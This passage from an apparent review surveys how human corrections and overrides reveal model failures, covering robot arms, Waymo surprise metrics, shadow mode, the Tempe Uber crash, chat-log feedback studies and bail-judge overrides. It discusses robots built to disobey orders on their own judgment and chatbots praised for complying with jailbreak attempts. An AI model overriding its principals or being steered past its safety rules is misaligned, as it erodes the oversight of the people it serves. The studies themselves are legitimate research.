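Bobu and colleagues confirmed this in a third experiment, where another 12 people corrected the arm while it was learning. The arm carried the cup too high or at the wrong angle, and the software either had the relevant feature or lacked it. One version learned fully from every push, while the other learned less from pushes it explained poorly. When the feature was missing, the second version's movements ended up significantly closer to the ones people had been told to teach. When the feature was present, the two versions didn't differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the second version, but they didn't find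 it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted.

That last result is understandable, because learning less from a push meant to correct the cup's angle doesn't make the cup upright. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask for clarification or, in some settings, dismiss the correction and carry on. But if the robot dismisses a correction without recording it, the developer loses the evidence that would reveal the missing feature.

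Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β also can't distinguish an incomplete list of features from a wrong formula for how people choose. They consider missed detections the biggest limitation. The more hypotheses a robot has, the more likely one of them is to explain any single correction, so detection requires many varied corrections.

### Orders that make no sense to the robot

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses people's orders to look for features missing from a robot's model of what they want. The robot infers what a person wants from the orders it receives, then does whatever best serves those wants, even if that means disobeying. The paper proves that such a robot can outperform one that always obeys if people sometimes give poor orders and the robot's model is right. If the model lacks a feature the person cares about, the robot disobeys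 too often and can do worse than one that always obeys.

A robot can use a person's first order to check whether its model is missing something. One standard method picks the preferences that make the person's orders so far most probable. After a single order, it will find preferences that make this order the best choice, if any exist, and the robot will obey. If the method would instead lead the robot to disobey, that suggests the model is missing something, and the robot can respond by deferring to the person.

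Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions that score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features. Whatever weights a person puts on the features, the middle action is never the single best one. A person who orders it either has made a mistake or cares about something other than these two features. One order isn't enough to tell which, but people are unlikely to keep making the same mistake by chance.

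The test is weak when the robot is missing only a few features. Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten actions that had random scores on ten features. Even if the robot has only nine of these features, each of the ten actions is the best under some set of weights, so the robot can't detect the gap from the first order. They also recommend giving robots more features, because extra features make them more obedient. That is safer for the person giving orders, but Bobu and colleagues found that it makes misspecification harder to detect.

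### Surprising behavior in traffic

Cars record far more human behavior than laboratory robots do, and developers need a way to find the informative moments. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023), a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, compares four measures of surprise. All four use a neural network that predicts a probability distribution over each nearby vehicle's future positions.

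Two of the measures compare a vehicle's actual position with an earlier prediction. One is surprisal, but it is above zero even when the most likely outcome happens, and because position is continuous, it depends on how finely one divides the road. The other is the researchers' alternative, residual information, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the most likely outcome's probability to that of the actual outcome. For the three steps in the drone example with β = 1, residual information is 0, 1 and 2 nats, while surprisal is about 0.4, 1.4 and 2.4.

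The other two measures compare an earlier and a later prediction about the same future moment. Bayesian surprise is the divergence of the later prediction from the earlier one. It can be high even when nothing odd has happened, because new information also resolves earlier uncertainty. Antithesis, the researchers' other new measure, counts only outcomes that were unexpected before and have become more likely. An outcome is unexpected if its log probability is below the average for the earlier prediction.

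In an invented example, a car on a highway has its turn signal on, and the first prediction gives a 49% chance that it stays in its lane, a 49% chance that it changes lanes and a 2% chance that it brakes hard.

| Later prediction (stay, change, brake) | Bayesian surprise | Antithesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 98%, 1% | 0.63 nats | 0 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 1.68 nats | 2.04 nats |

Only the hard braking counts as surprising by antithesis. The cutoff can give odd results, though. If the first prediction had been 70%, 28% and 2%, a lane change would have counted as unexpected despite its 28% probability.

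The researchers applied the measures to two events recorded by Waymo vehicles. In one, a car suddenly cut in front of another. In the other, a car braked abruptly during a right turn, and the car behind had to respond. The researchers expected the measures to peak at these moments, and the new ones gave clearer signals than the existing ones, with antithesis at zero more of the time. But the researchers had selected both events because they were surprising, so the results don't show how often the measures would peak at ordinary moments or fail to peak at dangerous ones.

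Waymo's researchers use the network's predictions to represent what a road user would reasonably expect, rather than to map the network's competence, so they interpret a peak as surprising behavior by a driver. A developer testing the network would interpret the same peak as a possible error in its predictions. The peak alone isn't enough to tell which interpretation is right, and both may be. For example, a planner shouldn't learn to copy a dangerous cut-in, but the behavior model still has to assign such cut-ins about the right probability because they happen.

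In *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025) look for informative scenes without waiting for anyone to do something unusual. They replace a car's recorded past movements with other short maneuvers, such as a turn, and measure how much a neural network's predictions for the surrounding vehicles change. A large change means those vehicles' behavior depends heavily on what the car does.

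Five people each compared 1,000 pairs of scenes and judged which scene in each pair was more interactive. The researchers trained a model on these judgments and used it to rank all the scenes. The best version of surprise potential had a correlation of more than 0.82 with this ranking, while simple rules based on quantities such as speed and distance had correlations of less than 0.3. The ranking model is itself built on a motion-prediction network, so it might agree with surprise potential more than people would.

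Scenes with higher surprise potential scores were also harder, leaving two test planners less time before a potential collision. Training a planner more often on high-scoring scenes improved its performance, but concentrating too heavily on a few of them made it worse. Most false positives came from unstable predictions, which changed a lot after a small change in the input. These are errors when the goal is to find interactive scenes, but they may be useful for mapping the predictor's competence, because a prediction that changes sharply for no good reason is probably unreliable.

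### Shadow mode

Shadow mode tests a car's software while a person drives. The software receives live sensor data and plans what it would do, but doesn't control the car. When the driver's action differs enough from the plan, the car saves the data from that moment for engineers to examine. A large fleet can collect these deviations in situations that nobody thought to include in a test.

Public sources show that engineers have worked on shadow-mode testing, but they contain less about its results. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026), a paper on collecting driving data, cites a 2022 US patent application on the method and a study from the same year that describes predicting critical events as a first step toward testing adaptive cruise control this way. Tesla has said since 2016 that it runs software in shadow mode in customers' cars, but this is the company's own account. To judge how well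 disagreements between drivers and software locate failures, outsiders would need to know how many disagreements engineers examined and in how many of those the software was wrong.

Even with full access to the data, engineers can find it hard to tell whether the driver's choice or the software's was better. Suppose a driver brakes when the software would have kept going. The software failed if a child was about to run into the road, but probably didn't if the driver was looking for a house number. If the software would have braked half a second later than the driver, the recording can't show whether that would have been soon enough, because the car had already slowed down. Engineers can simulate what would have happened, but the simulation has to predict how everyone else would have reacted, so it depends on a behavior model too.

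Shadow mode also misses some failures. If the driver and the software both overlook a cyclist, shadow mode records no disagreement. The software also encounters only situations that a human driver has steered into. The taxi-route networks in the first section did well on ordinary trips but much worse after forced detours. A planner could likewise do well in shadow mode but poorly once its own small errors had taken the car somewhere a person would not have driven.

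### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was traveling at 45 mph, and its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from more than 100 meters away. It tracked her until impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

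Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The software's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians," according to an NTSB document quoted by Fortune (2019). The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and Streetsblog (2019) quotes the NTSB as linking these changes to the software's failure to predict her path. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that 1.2 seconds before impact, the software identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path. By then the car was less than 25 meters away, too close to brake safely.

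This was misspecification with fatal consequences. The software had no category for a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, so better estimates of how pedestrians behave at crosswalks would not have helped. Herzberg's crossing broke Arizona law, and the NTSB thought that drugs might have impaired her judgment. Both points are relevant to the causes of the crash, but they don't excuse the flaw in the behavior model, because people often cross roads outside crosswalks and driving software has to account for that.

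A confidence estimate might have fallen after several seconds of failed predictions and made the car slow down early. This is speculation. The software would have had to keep comparing its predictions with the pedestrian's movements even when it reclassified her, and the car would have had to act on the result. Uber's system didn't use emergency braking to reduce the force of an unavoidable crash, and the company had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber relied on the human operator, who was looking down toward her phone and looked up about a second before impact.

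The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It found that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated safety risk" of the software's limitations, including its inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path. Uber later made Volvo's warning and braking systems available while its own software was driving.

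## User corrections in chat logs

Few outsiders can examine the deviations from shadow mode, but some large collections of chat logs are public. In these logs, a user's reply such as "That's wrong" is a deviation. Much of the research uses two collections. WildChat contains over a million conversations with ChatGPT, from people who got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, from a website where people compare chatbots.

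### Finding the corrections

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted users' reactions into five types. One of the researchers went through the first 300 LMSYS conversations with more than one user message, dropped those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 pieces of feedback in the remaining 223.

| Type | Example | Cases |
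|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Correction with the answer | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Correction without the answer | "You're wrong" | 13 |
| Praise | "Thank you" | 9 |

A rephrased request may mean that the model misunderstood or that the first request was vague. A correction that includes the right answer gives the developer a claim to check, and it is also much more likely to fix the model's answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 81 trivia questions that it had answered wrongly twice. Asking repeatedly fixed three answers by the tenth turn, and starting a new chat fixed none. A message containing the right answer fixed 75% to 95% of them, depending on the wording.

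To process the whole collection, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a language model, Mixtral, each conversation and the definitions of the five types, and asked it to copy out the words that contained feedback and name their type. A script then discarded any output whose words didn't appear in the user's messages. This produced 173,859 pieces of feedback, about 15 negative for every positive one.

The extraction was not very accurate. Mixtral marked 134 passages in the conversations that the researcher had annotated, and 58 of them matched the annotations, a precision of 43%. It found about 58% of the annotated feedback, which is its recall. When the type of feedback also had to match, precision fell to 28% and recall to 38%. Some of the errors are debatable. One user asked how a chatbot worked and then whether they could make one on their own computer. Mixtral labeled the second question a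 request for clarification, while the researcher considered it a new question.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) set a harder test by labeling every user message after the first in 109 conversations. With a better prompt, GPT-4o-mini reached 61% precision but only 36% recall. Current models would probably do better, but a developer who compares topics by their number of corrections should still check that the extractor works about equally well on each.

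### From a log entry to a claim about the model

Suppose the chatbot from the first section offers store credit for the broken kettle because it treats the warranty as expired. The customer replies, "No, the warranty has another month. Can you refund me?" The extractor should mark the first sentence as a correction that supplies the answer and leave out the second, which is a new request. The developer then needs to check the purchase record. If it shows the customer is right, the chatbot was wrong in this one case.

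A claim about the model requires more cases. The developer could check the dates in 100 warranty conversations where the customer corrected the chatbot and 100 where the customer did not. Suppose the chatbot was wrong in 60 of the first group and 10 of the second, and 55 of these 70 errors concerned refurbished goods. The developer could then propose that the chatbot miscalculates warranties on refurbished goods, and test this by asking it about products that no customer has mentioned. Checking only the conversations with corrections would have missed the ten errors that customers did not correct.

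### When users give feedback, and whether it improves models

Users often give feedback when a conversation continues past the first answer. Liu and colleagues found it in 30 of the 34 second messages in a random sample of WildChat conversations, although their definition of feedback is broad and the sample is small. They also tested two other explanations for negative feedback, refusals and poor prompts. Refusals were not a major cause, since they made up less than 3% of the chatbots' responses and were about equally common whatever the feedback. Poor prompts may explain some of the complaints in LMSYS, where prompts that drew negative feedback were slightly worse than random ones, but WildChat showed no such difference.

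Praise was a poor sign of competence. In both collections, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than others, because users tended to praise chatbots for complying with inappropriate requests. Many of the praised answers in LMSYS were failures that came from attempts to get around a model's safety rules.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to users' prompts, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained two small models on 20,000 of these answers. The table shows the results for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests. Higher scores are better on both.

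| Training answers | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Prompts that drew complaints, written without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Prompts that drew complaints, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped on short questions and hurt on complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

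The first two rows are more informative about competence boundaries. If complaints mark the prompts that models handle worst, training on those prompts should help more than training on random ones. It did for Vicuna on MT-Bench, but not for Mistral or on WildBench. This is a weak test because the users had complained about answers from other models, which may have had different weaknesses.

### Automated judges and corrected answers

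Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in September 2026 with *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, which argues that feedback is useful and that flawed evaluation had hidden its value. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant small errors in answers to 500 hard questions. It swapped cause and effect, deleted a crucial detail, replaced a name or reversed a logical condition. In one example, it changed an instruction to delete inactive users from a database so that it deleted all users. For each error, Gemini also wrote a message, in the role of a user, explaining how to fix it.

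A large model, Gemini 3 Flash itself, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, then revised the answers with and without this message. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. A stronger Gemini model judged whether each revision resolved the issue.

| Errors and model | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
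| Planted errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, small model | 26% | 53% |

Vaguer feedback also helped. In a smaller test on planted errors, the large model fixed 92.8% of them when given only a description of the problem and 89.7% when told only that there was one.

The results on planted errors are convincing, and human annotators largely agreed with the judge, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). But the correction messages in that test were always right, because the model that planted the error also wrote the correction. Real users can be wrong, and the test on real conversations couldn't detect this. It counted a revision as successful if it did what the user had asked, which clearly favors a model that has seen the request. Human agreement with the judge was also low on the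 real data, with a kappa of 0.24.

The real cases were also selected. Gemini 3 Flash classified only 47.9% of the feedback as applicable to everyone who asked the same question, and a human annotator agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its classifications. Much of the rest was personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. So the experiment on real conversations shows that models can act on feedback, but provides little evidence of how often the feedback identifies an actual error.

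Don-Yehiya and colleagues also examined why earlier evaluations had favored answers written without feedback. Researchers often ask a model to judge which of two answers is better. The team selected cases where only the revision made with feedback resolved the issue, so a good judge should always choose it. On planted errors, the judge chose it in 54.6% of the large model's cases and 80.9% of the small model's. On real conversations, the figures were 34% and 54%. The judge could also declare a tie, so it didn't necessarily choose the unresolved answer in the remaining cases. Revisions made without feedback tended to change style more and content less, and the judge favored stylistic changes.

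Some of the judge's apparent mistakes on real conversations may not be mistakes. The judge's input included the user's original question but not the complaint, so it lacked any wishes the question left out. People also often disagreed about which revisions had resolved the issue, so some of the selected cases probably had no clear winner. The planted errors are better evidence of bias because the correct answer was known.

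The bias was larger for errors that the judge could fix only with feedback. When Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of Qwen's revisions, it chose the corrected answer 72.2% of the time for these errors, compared with 87.7% for errors it could fix unaided. Using a similar model as the only judge of user corrections is therefore risky, because it is likely to reject valid ones near the limit of its own competence. Liu and colleagues also used automated judges, so bias may explain part of their mixed results, but nobody has rescored their models to measure how much.

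### Learning from the user's next message

Despite this dispute, researchers have continued to train models on conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) did so with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, developed a method that needs no separate reward. It compares the probability that the model gives to each word of an answer before and after it sees the user's next message. If *x* is the conversation so far, *o* the next message and *y*ᵢ the *i*-th word (strictly, a word or part of one), the training signal is

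*A*ᵢ = ln [P(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, earlier words) / P(*y*ᵢ | *x*, earlier words)].

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. Suppose the model originally gave a 60% probability to continuing after "YES", but gives only 3% after seeing the objection. The signal is ln(0.03/0.60) ≈ −3.0, so training makes the continuation less likely. If the probability of "YES" itself rises from 80% to 90%, its signal is about +0.12, so training slightly reinforces it.

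The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a collection selected for feedback. Its score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its score on hard math and coding prompts rose from 14.0% to 15.5%. When they trained it on 14,000 random conversations instead, its instruction-following score rose to 84.5%, but its score on the hard prompts fell to 13.4%.

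If the user leaves, there is no next message for the model to learn from. If the user changes the subject, the signal is usually close to zero but occasionally slightly positive, as if the user had mildly approved. Mistaken corrections are a greater danger. If the user's objection lowers the probability the model gives to its correct answer, training will make that answer less likely in the future. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't distinguish benign from adversarial feedback.

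Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, call this problem a "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma". Feedback that differs greatly from a model's predictions may contain knowledge the model lacks or may be worthless, and the model can't distinguish the two. Their system, UNO, turns each complaint into rules for a better answer and has the model predict the rules without seeing the complaint. If the two sets of rules are similar across a group of related conversations, UNO trains the model on them directly. If not, it trains a separate critic that suggests changes to the model's draft answers.

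Bayes' rule shows why feedback that differs greatly from a model's expectations is harder to filter. Suppose that 70% of feedback is useful and that useful feedback is ten times as likely as noise to match the model's expectations. A matching piece of feedback is then noise with a probability of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 10) ≈ 4%. If useful feedback and noise are equally likely to differ greatly from those expectations, a piece that differs greatly is noise with a probability of 30%, the same as for feedback overall. If this pattern holds, a model is worst at filtering feedback where it has the most to learn, but Wang and colleagues assume the pattern instead of measuring it.

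On a benchmark that relies mainly on simulated users, UNO raised Qwen3-8B's score on short questions with long answers from 74.4 to 77.1. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered it to about 70. On short questions with short answers, one form of ordinary fine-tuning also raised the score, but by less than UNO did.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, tested how missing and misleading feedback affect an agent's learning. Their agent receives one piece of feedback per task from a simulated user. It then makes seven more attempts in copies of the workspace and scores them with a checklist based on the feedback, the task and its first attempt. The researchers removed half the feedback, or made 20%, 50% or 80% of it misleading. Performance declined gradually. Even when 80% of the feedback was misleading, the agent did better than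 it did without training, and better than a version whose checklist used only the task description.

Tan and colleagues attribute this to the checklist, which still reflects the task and the agent's work when the feedback is wrong. But the test lasted only 20 training steps. Real users may also share a misconception, and an error that many people repeat could do more damage than scattered errors.

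### How often users are wrong

Few studies measure how many corrections are mistaken. Huang's comparison of real and simulated users, which covers 1,777 WildChat conversations, is one of the closest. The table shows how often the real users pushed back, depending on whether a language model judged the chatbot to be right.

| Chatbot's reply | Users who pushed back when it was right | Users who pushed back when it was wrong |
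|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Endorsed the user's position | 7.2% | 12.2% |

Users reacted more to whether the chatbot disagreed with them than to whether it was right. Combined with the overall pushback rates, these figures imply that the chatbot was right in about seven in ten of the cases where users pushed back. When the chatbot had challenged a user, pushback raised the probability that the chatbot was wrong only from about 27% to 31%.

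The result was more favorable to users when a different judge, Claude Opus 5.5, assessed a smaller set of challenges. It considered 80 right and 64 wrong. Users had pushed back against 11 of the right ones and 17 of the wrong ones, so by its judgment most of these pushbacks were justified. The two judges agreed moderately (kappa = 0.52). Both results concern positions that users had already taken and might want to defend. Users who report that a program crashes are probably right much more often.

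Users with strong convictions can also reject correct answers to factual questions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a user who asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded the correct answers as propaganda. A developer who counted this user's complaints as model errors would wrongly conclude that the model was weak on the subject.

Other corrections express taste. If one person asks for a more formal version of an email, the model failed to predict that person's preference, but its first draft may have suited most people. If nearly everyone who requests a work email then asks for a more formal one, the model is wrong about what people usually want. The developer can tell these cases apart by counting how many users share the preference.

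### What silence hides

Most failures in chat logs may produce no complaint. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 assess 100,000 English WildChat conversations. It found failures in 62,557 of them. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these, a clear sign in 12%, and mixed signs in the rest.

The 79% overstates how often people choose to stay silent, because 63% of the conversations contained only one user message. A person who leaves after the first answer may have what they need, have given up, or be checking the answer elsewhere, and the log looks the same in all three cases. In conversations with more than one user message, 50% of failures were invisible. Older data show a similar gap. In 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, annotators found 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback (Don-Yehiya et al., 2024).

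Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 WildChat prompts. Failure rates fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures again counted as invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so nobody could have complained about them, and the test doesn't show how people react to the newer models' errors.

People can only correct the errors they notice. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where mistakes are easier to verify and many users are experts. In creative writing, chatbots often worked toward a different goal from the user's, and neither side mentioned it. Factual errors can be especially hard to spot. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* checked 50 conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained an error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented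 books attributed to real authors. In two cases, the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. One user who caught a chatbot inventing facts was an expert on Italian comics and had set out to test it.

People who say they know a subject well may not be the ones whose corrections deserve trust. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered questions with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot was wrong, those who trusted it more did worse, and so did those who considered themselves more familiar with the topic.

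Even expert users let important errors through. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions between AI coding agents and open-source developers who chose to make their logs public. The developers pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. When the agent wrote virtually all the committed code, developers kept 65.0% of its lines, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. Yet an automatic scanner found that this code introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per committed line as jointly written code. Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher acceptance may reflect less scrutiny. Code with a security hole can still run correctly, so a developer who only checks that it works has no reason to object.

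AI companies hold much larger logs but publish only summaries of them. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* examined conversations in which Claude produced a document, a small app or something similar. Users gave more detailed instructions in these conversations than in others, but were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (by 3.7 points) or question Claude's reasoning (by 3.1 points). They may have tested the results outside the chat, which the log wouldn't show.

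The Decoder reports that the analysis covered almost 10,000 conversations. Users who refined their requests over several messages questioned Claude's reasoning 5.6 times as often as those who didn't, and pointed out missing context four times as often. Corrections therefore come disproportionately from people who work closely with the model. If other people mostly ask about different subjects, the model will appear more reliable on those subjects than it is.

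## When professionals override an algorithm

Researchers seldom learn who was right when a chatbot's user objects. Overrides by professionals can provide better evidence, because professionals often have information the algorithm lacks and their organizations record what happened next. Researchers can then check whether professionals override the algorithm mainly when it is wrong.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

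A software fault created an unplanned test at the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, described in the first section. Call workers there see a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide which reports to investigate, calculated from public records such as the family's history with the welfare and justice systems. After the tool's launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the displayed score was sometimes too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and checked whether workers had acted differently when the displayed score was wrong. The table covers calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15.

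| Correct score | Calls that workers investigated | Investigated calls that led to services |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than displayed | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Same or lower | About 30% | 15% |

The last column comes from social workers who visited the families, so it is a check independent of the algorithm. It confirms that the displayed scores understated the need in the first group, which the call workers had noticed.

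Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated overrated calls less often than correctly rated ones only in the highest bracket. The riskiest calls carried a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. They still closed 34% of all calls with the label and 43% of those that had it by mistake, so they investigated most of the mislabeled calls.

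De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers caught errors because they heard the call, could look up the family's records themselves, and had learned the job before the tool existed. The fault had corrupted the algorithm's inputs, but the workers could still see the correct information on their own screens. The study therefore shows that overrides can reveal bad inputs, but not whether workers would notice an algorithm that gives correct inputs the wrong weight, because the recalculated score would be wrong too.

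### Monitors who know no more than the model

An experiment with less-informed people had the opposite result. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked participants in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high-school students had ranked on a math test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and a recommended prediction from either a statistical model or another person. The two kinds of recommendation were almost identical, and 184 participants could adjust them.

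These participants adjusted 60% of the least accurate quarter of recommendations, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the rest. When they made adjustments, they changed the least accurate recommendations by less, 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the rest. The adjustment rates imply that about 24% of the adjusted recommendations had large errors, compared with 27% of those that participants left alone. A developer who used the adjustments to find the model's errors would have done slightly worse than by picking cases at random.

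The adjustments also made the predictions a little less accurate. The average error was 18.0 percentiles for participants who could adjust the recommendation and 17.4 for those who had to accept it.

These participants weren't experts and got no feedback, but they also saw only the nine facts that the model used. If a student did far better than those facts suggested, a participant would have had no way to tell. Hotline workers could catch errors because they had another source of information. Without one, even an expert would have little basis for knowing which predictions were wrong.

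### The outcomes nobody sees

Bail judges have both expertise and extra information, but many of their decisions prevent anyone from observing the outcome that would show whether they were right. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. The judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail, and an algorithm recommends one or the other. Judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations. By law, they may consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. The researchers count a missed date or a new arrest as misconduct, so the outcome they measure is close to what judges are supposed to predict.

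If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether release would have been safe. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because people's decisions determine which cases get an outcome, or label. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants. A judge releases 80, of whom 12 (15%) commit misconduct, and overrides the algorithm by detaining the other 20.

- If none of the 20 would have committed misconduct, all 20 overrides were false alarms, and following the algorithm would have produced a misconduct rate of 12%.
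- If all 20 would have, every override was right, and following the algorithm would have produced a rate of 32%.

The records are the same either way. We could assume that the 20 would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, but that assumes the judge knew nothing beyond the records, which is what we wanted to test. The problem is just as severe with real data. When Angelova and colleagues tried the best and worst assumptions about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

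They narrowed this range by using the court's case assignments, which are close to random because the court operates around the clock and judges rotate through its shifts. Judges who work similar shifts therefore see similar defendants, but some release more of them than others. If one judge released everybody, that judge's misconduct rate would be the rate for all defendants, including those other judges would have detained.

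No judge released everybody, so the researchers drew a line through the judges' release and misconduct rates and extended it to full release. For example, if judges who release 80% of defendants see 12% misconduct and those who release 90% see 13%, the line reaches 14% at full release. In the real data it reached 14.7%. The researchers repeated this for defendants below various risk scores. The defendants the algorithm would release, just over 80% of the total, had an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8%. If a judge released the same share and had a misconduct rate of 16%, that rate would be about 2 percentage points higher than the algorithm's.

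A judge who overrides the algorithm doesn't always disagree with it about risk. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but prefers to release more of them will override many recommendations to detain. Comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate corrects for this preference, so this judge scores the same as the algorithm.

The method relies on three main assumptions:

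- Assignment is as good as random among defendants who arrive at similar times. The defendants' recorded characteristics fit this.
- The line continues to 100%. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm, compared with 90% in the main analysis.
- Judges are trying to prevent misconduct. If some care mainly about serious crimes, counting every missed court date would make them look unskilled. Weighting misconduct by its cost to society barely changed the result (91%).

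### What the better judges knew

In the main estimate, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, although this figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

To see how judges could do worse than chance, we can estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. If the rate for all defendants would have been 14.7%, the rate for the detained would have been

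(14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) / 0.17 ≈ 9%.

By this estimate, the people in jail were safer than the people judges released. But the calculation is very sensitive to the extended line. If the 14.7% were one standard error higher or lower, the result would be about 15% or 3%.

Most overrides in this court are therefore poor evidence that the algorithm was wrong, but some judges' overrides are much better evidence than others'. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When a judge's earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate 1 point worse than the algorithm's, the judge's rate in the later cases was 0.69 points worse on average. A developer could use these records to give more weight to the overrides of judges who have done well, although the estimates for individual judges are imprecise.

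Angelova and colleagues also compared a better group of judges with the rest. They defined the better group generously, as every judge with less than a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm, but its misconduct rate was still on average 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's. The other group's rate was 3.5 points higher. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records. Models trained to imitate each group's decisions from those records performed almost identically. The better judges outperformed the model trained on their decisions, while the others did worse than theirs, so the difference between the groups probably came from information outside the algorithm's data.

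In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money when setting bail, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records show that the weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They also overreacted to hearings for people arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. Over the four shifts after such a hearing, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

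The better judges were also 9.3 points more likely to order drug and alcohol conditions, such as treatment, and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision. Some of their advantage may therefore come from changing defendants' behavior rather than predicting it better. In that case, their success would not show that the algorithm had misjudged the original risk.

These results come from one city and one fairly simple algorithm. In *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found only limited evidence on when overrides improve or worsen decisions.

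### Testing for information the algorithm lacks

Even the weaker judges may know something useful. The test from *Auditing for Human Expertise*, described in the first section, looks for such knowledge by checking whether human choices predict outcomes among cases that the algorithm can't tell apart.

Suppose a hospital has ten pairs of patients, and the two patients in each pair have identical records. In every pair, a doctor admits one patient and sends the other home, and exactly one of the two turns out to be seriously ill. If the doctor knows only what is in the records, the chance of admitting the right patient in each pair is 50%, and the chance of getting at least nine of the ten pairs right is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. A doctor who does this well has probably noticed something that isn't in the records.

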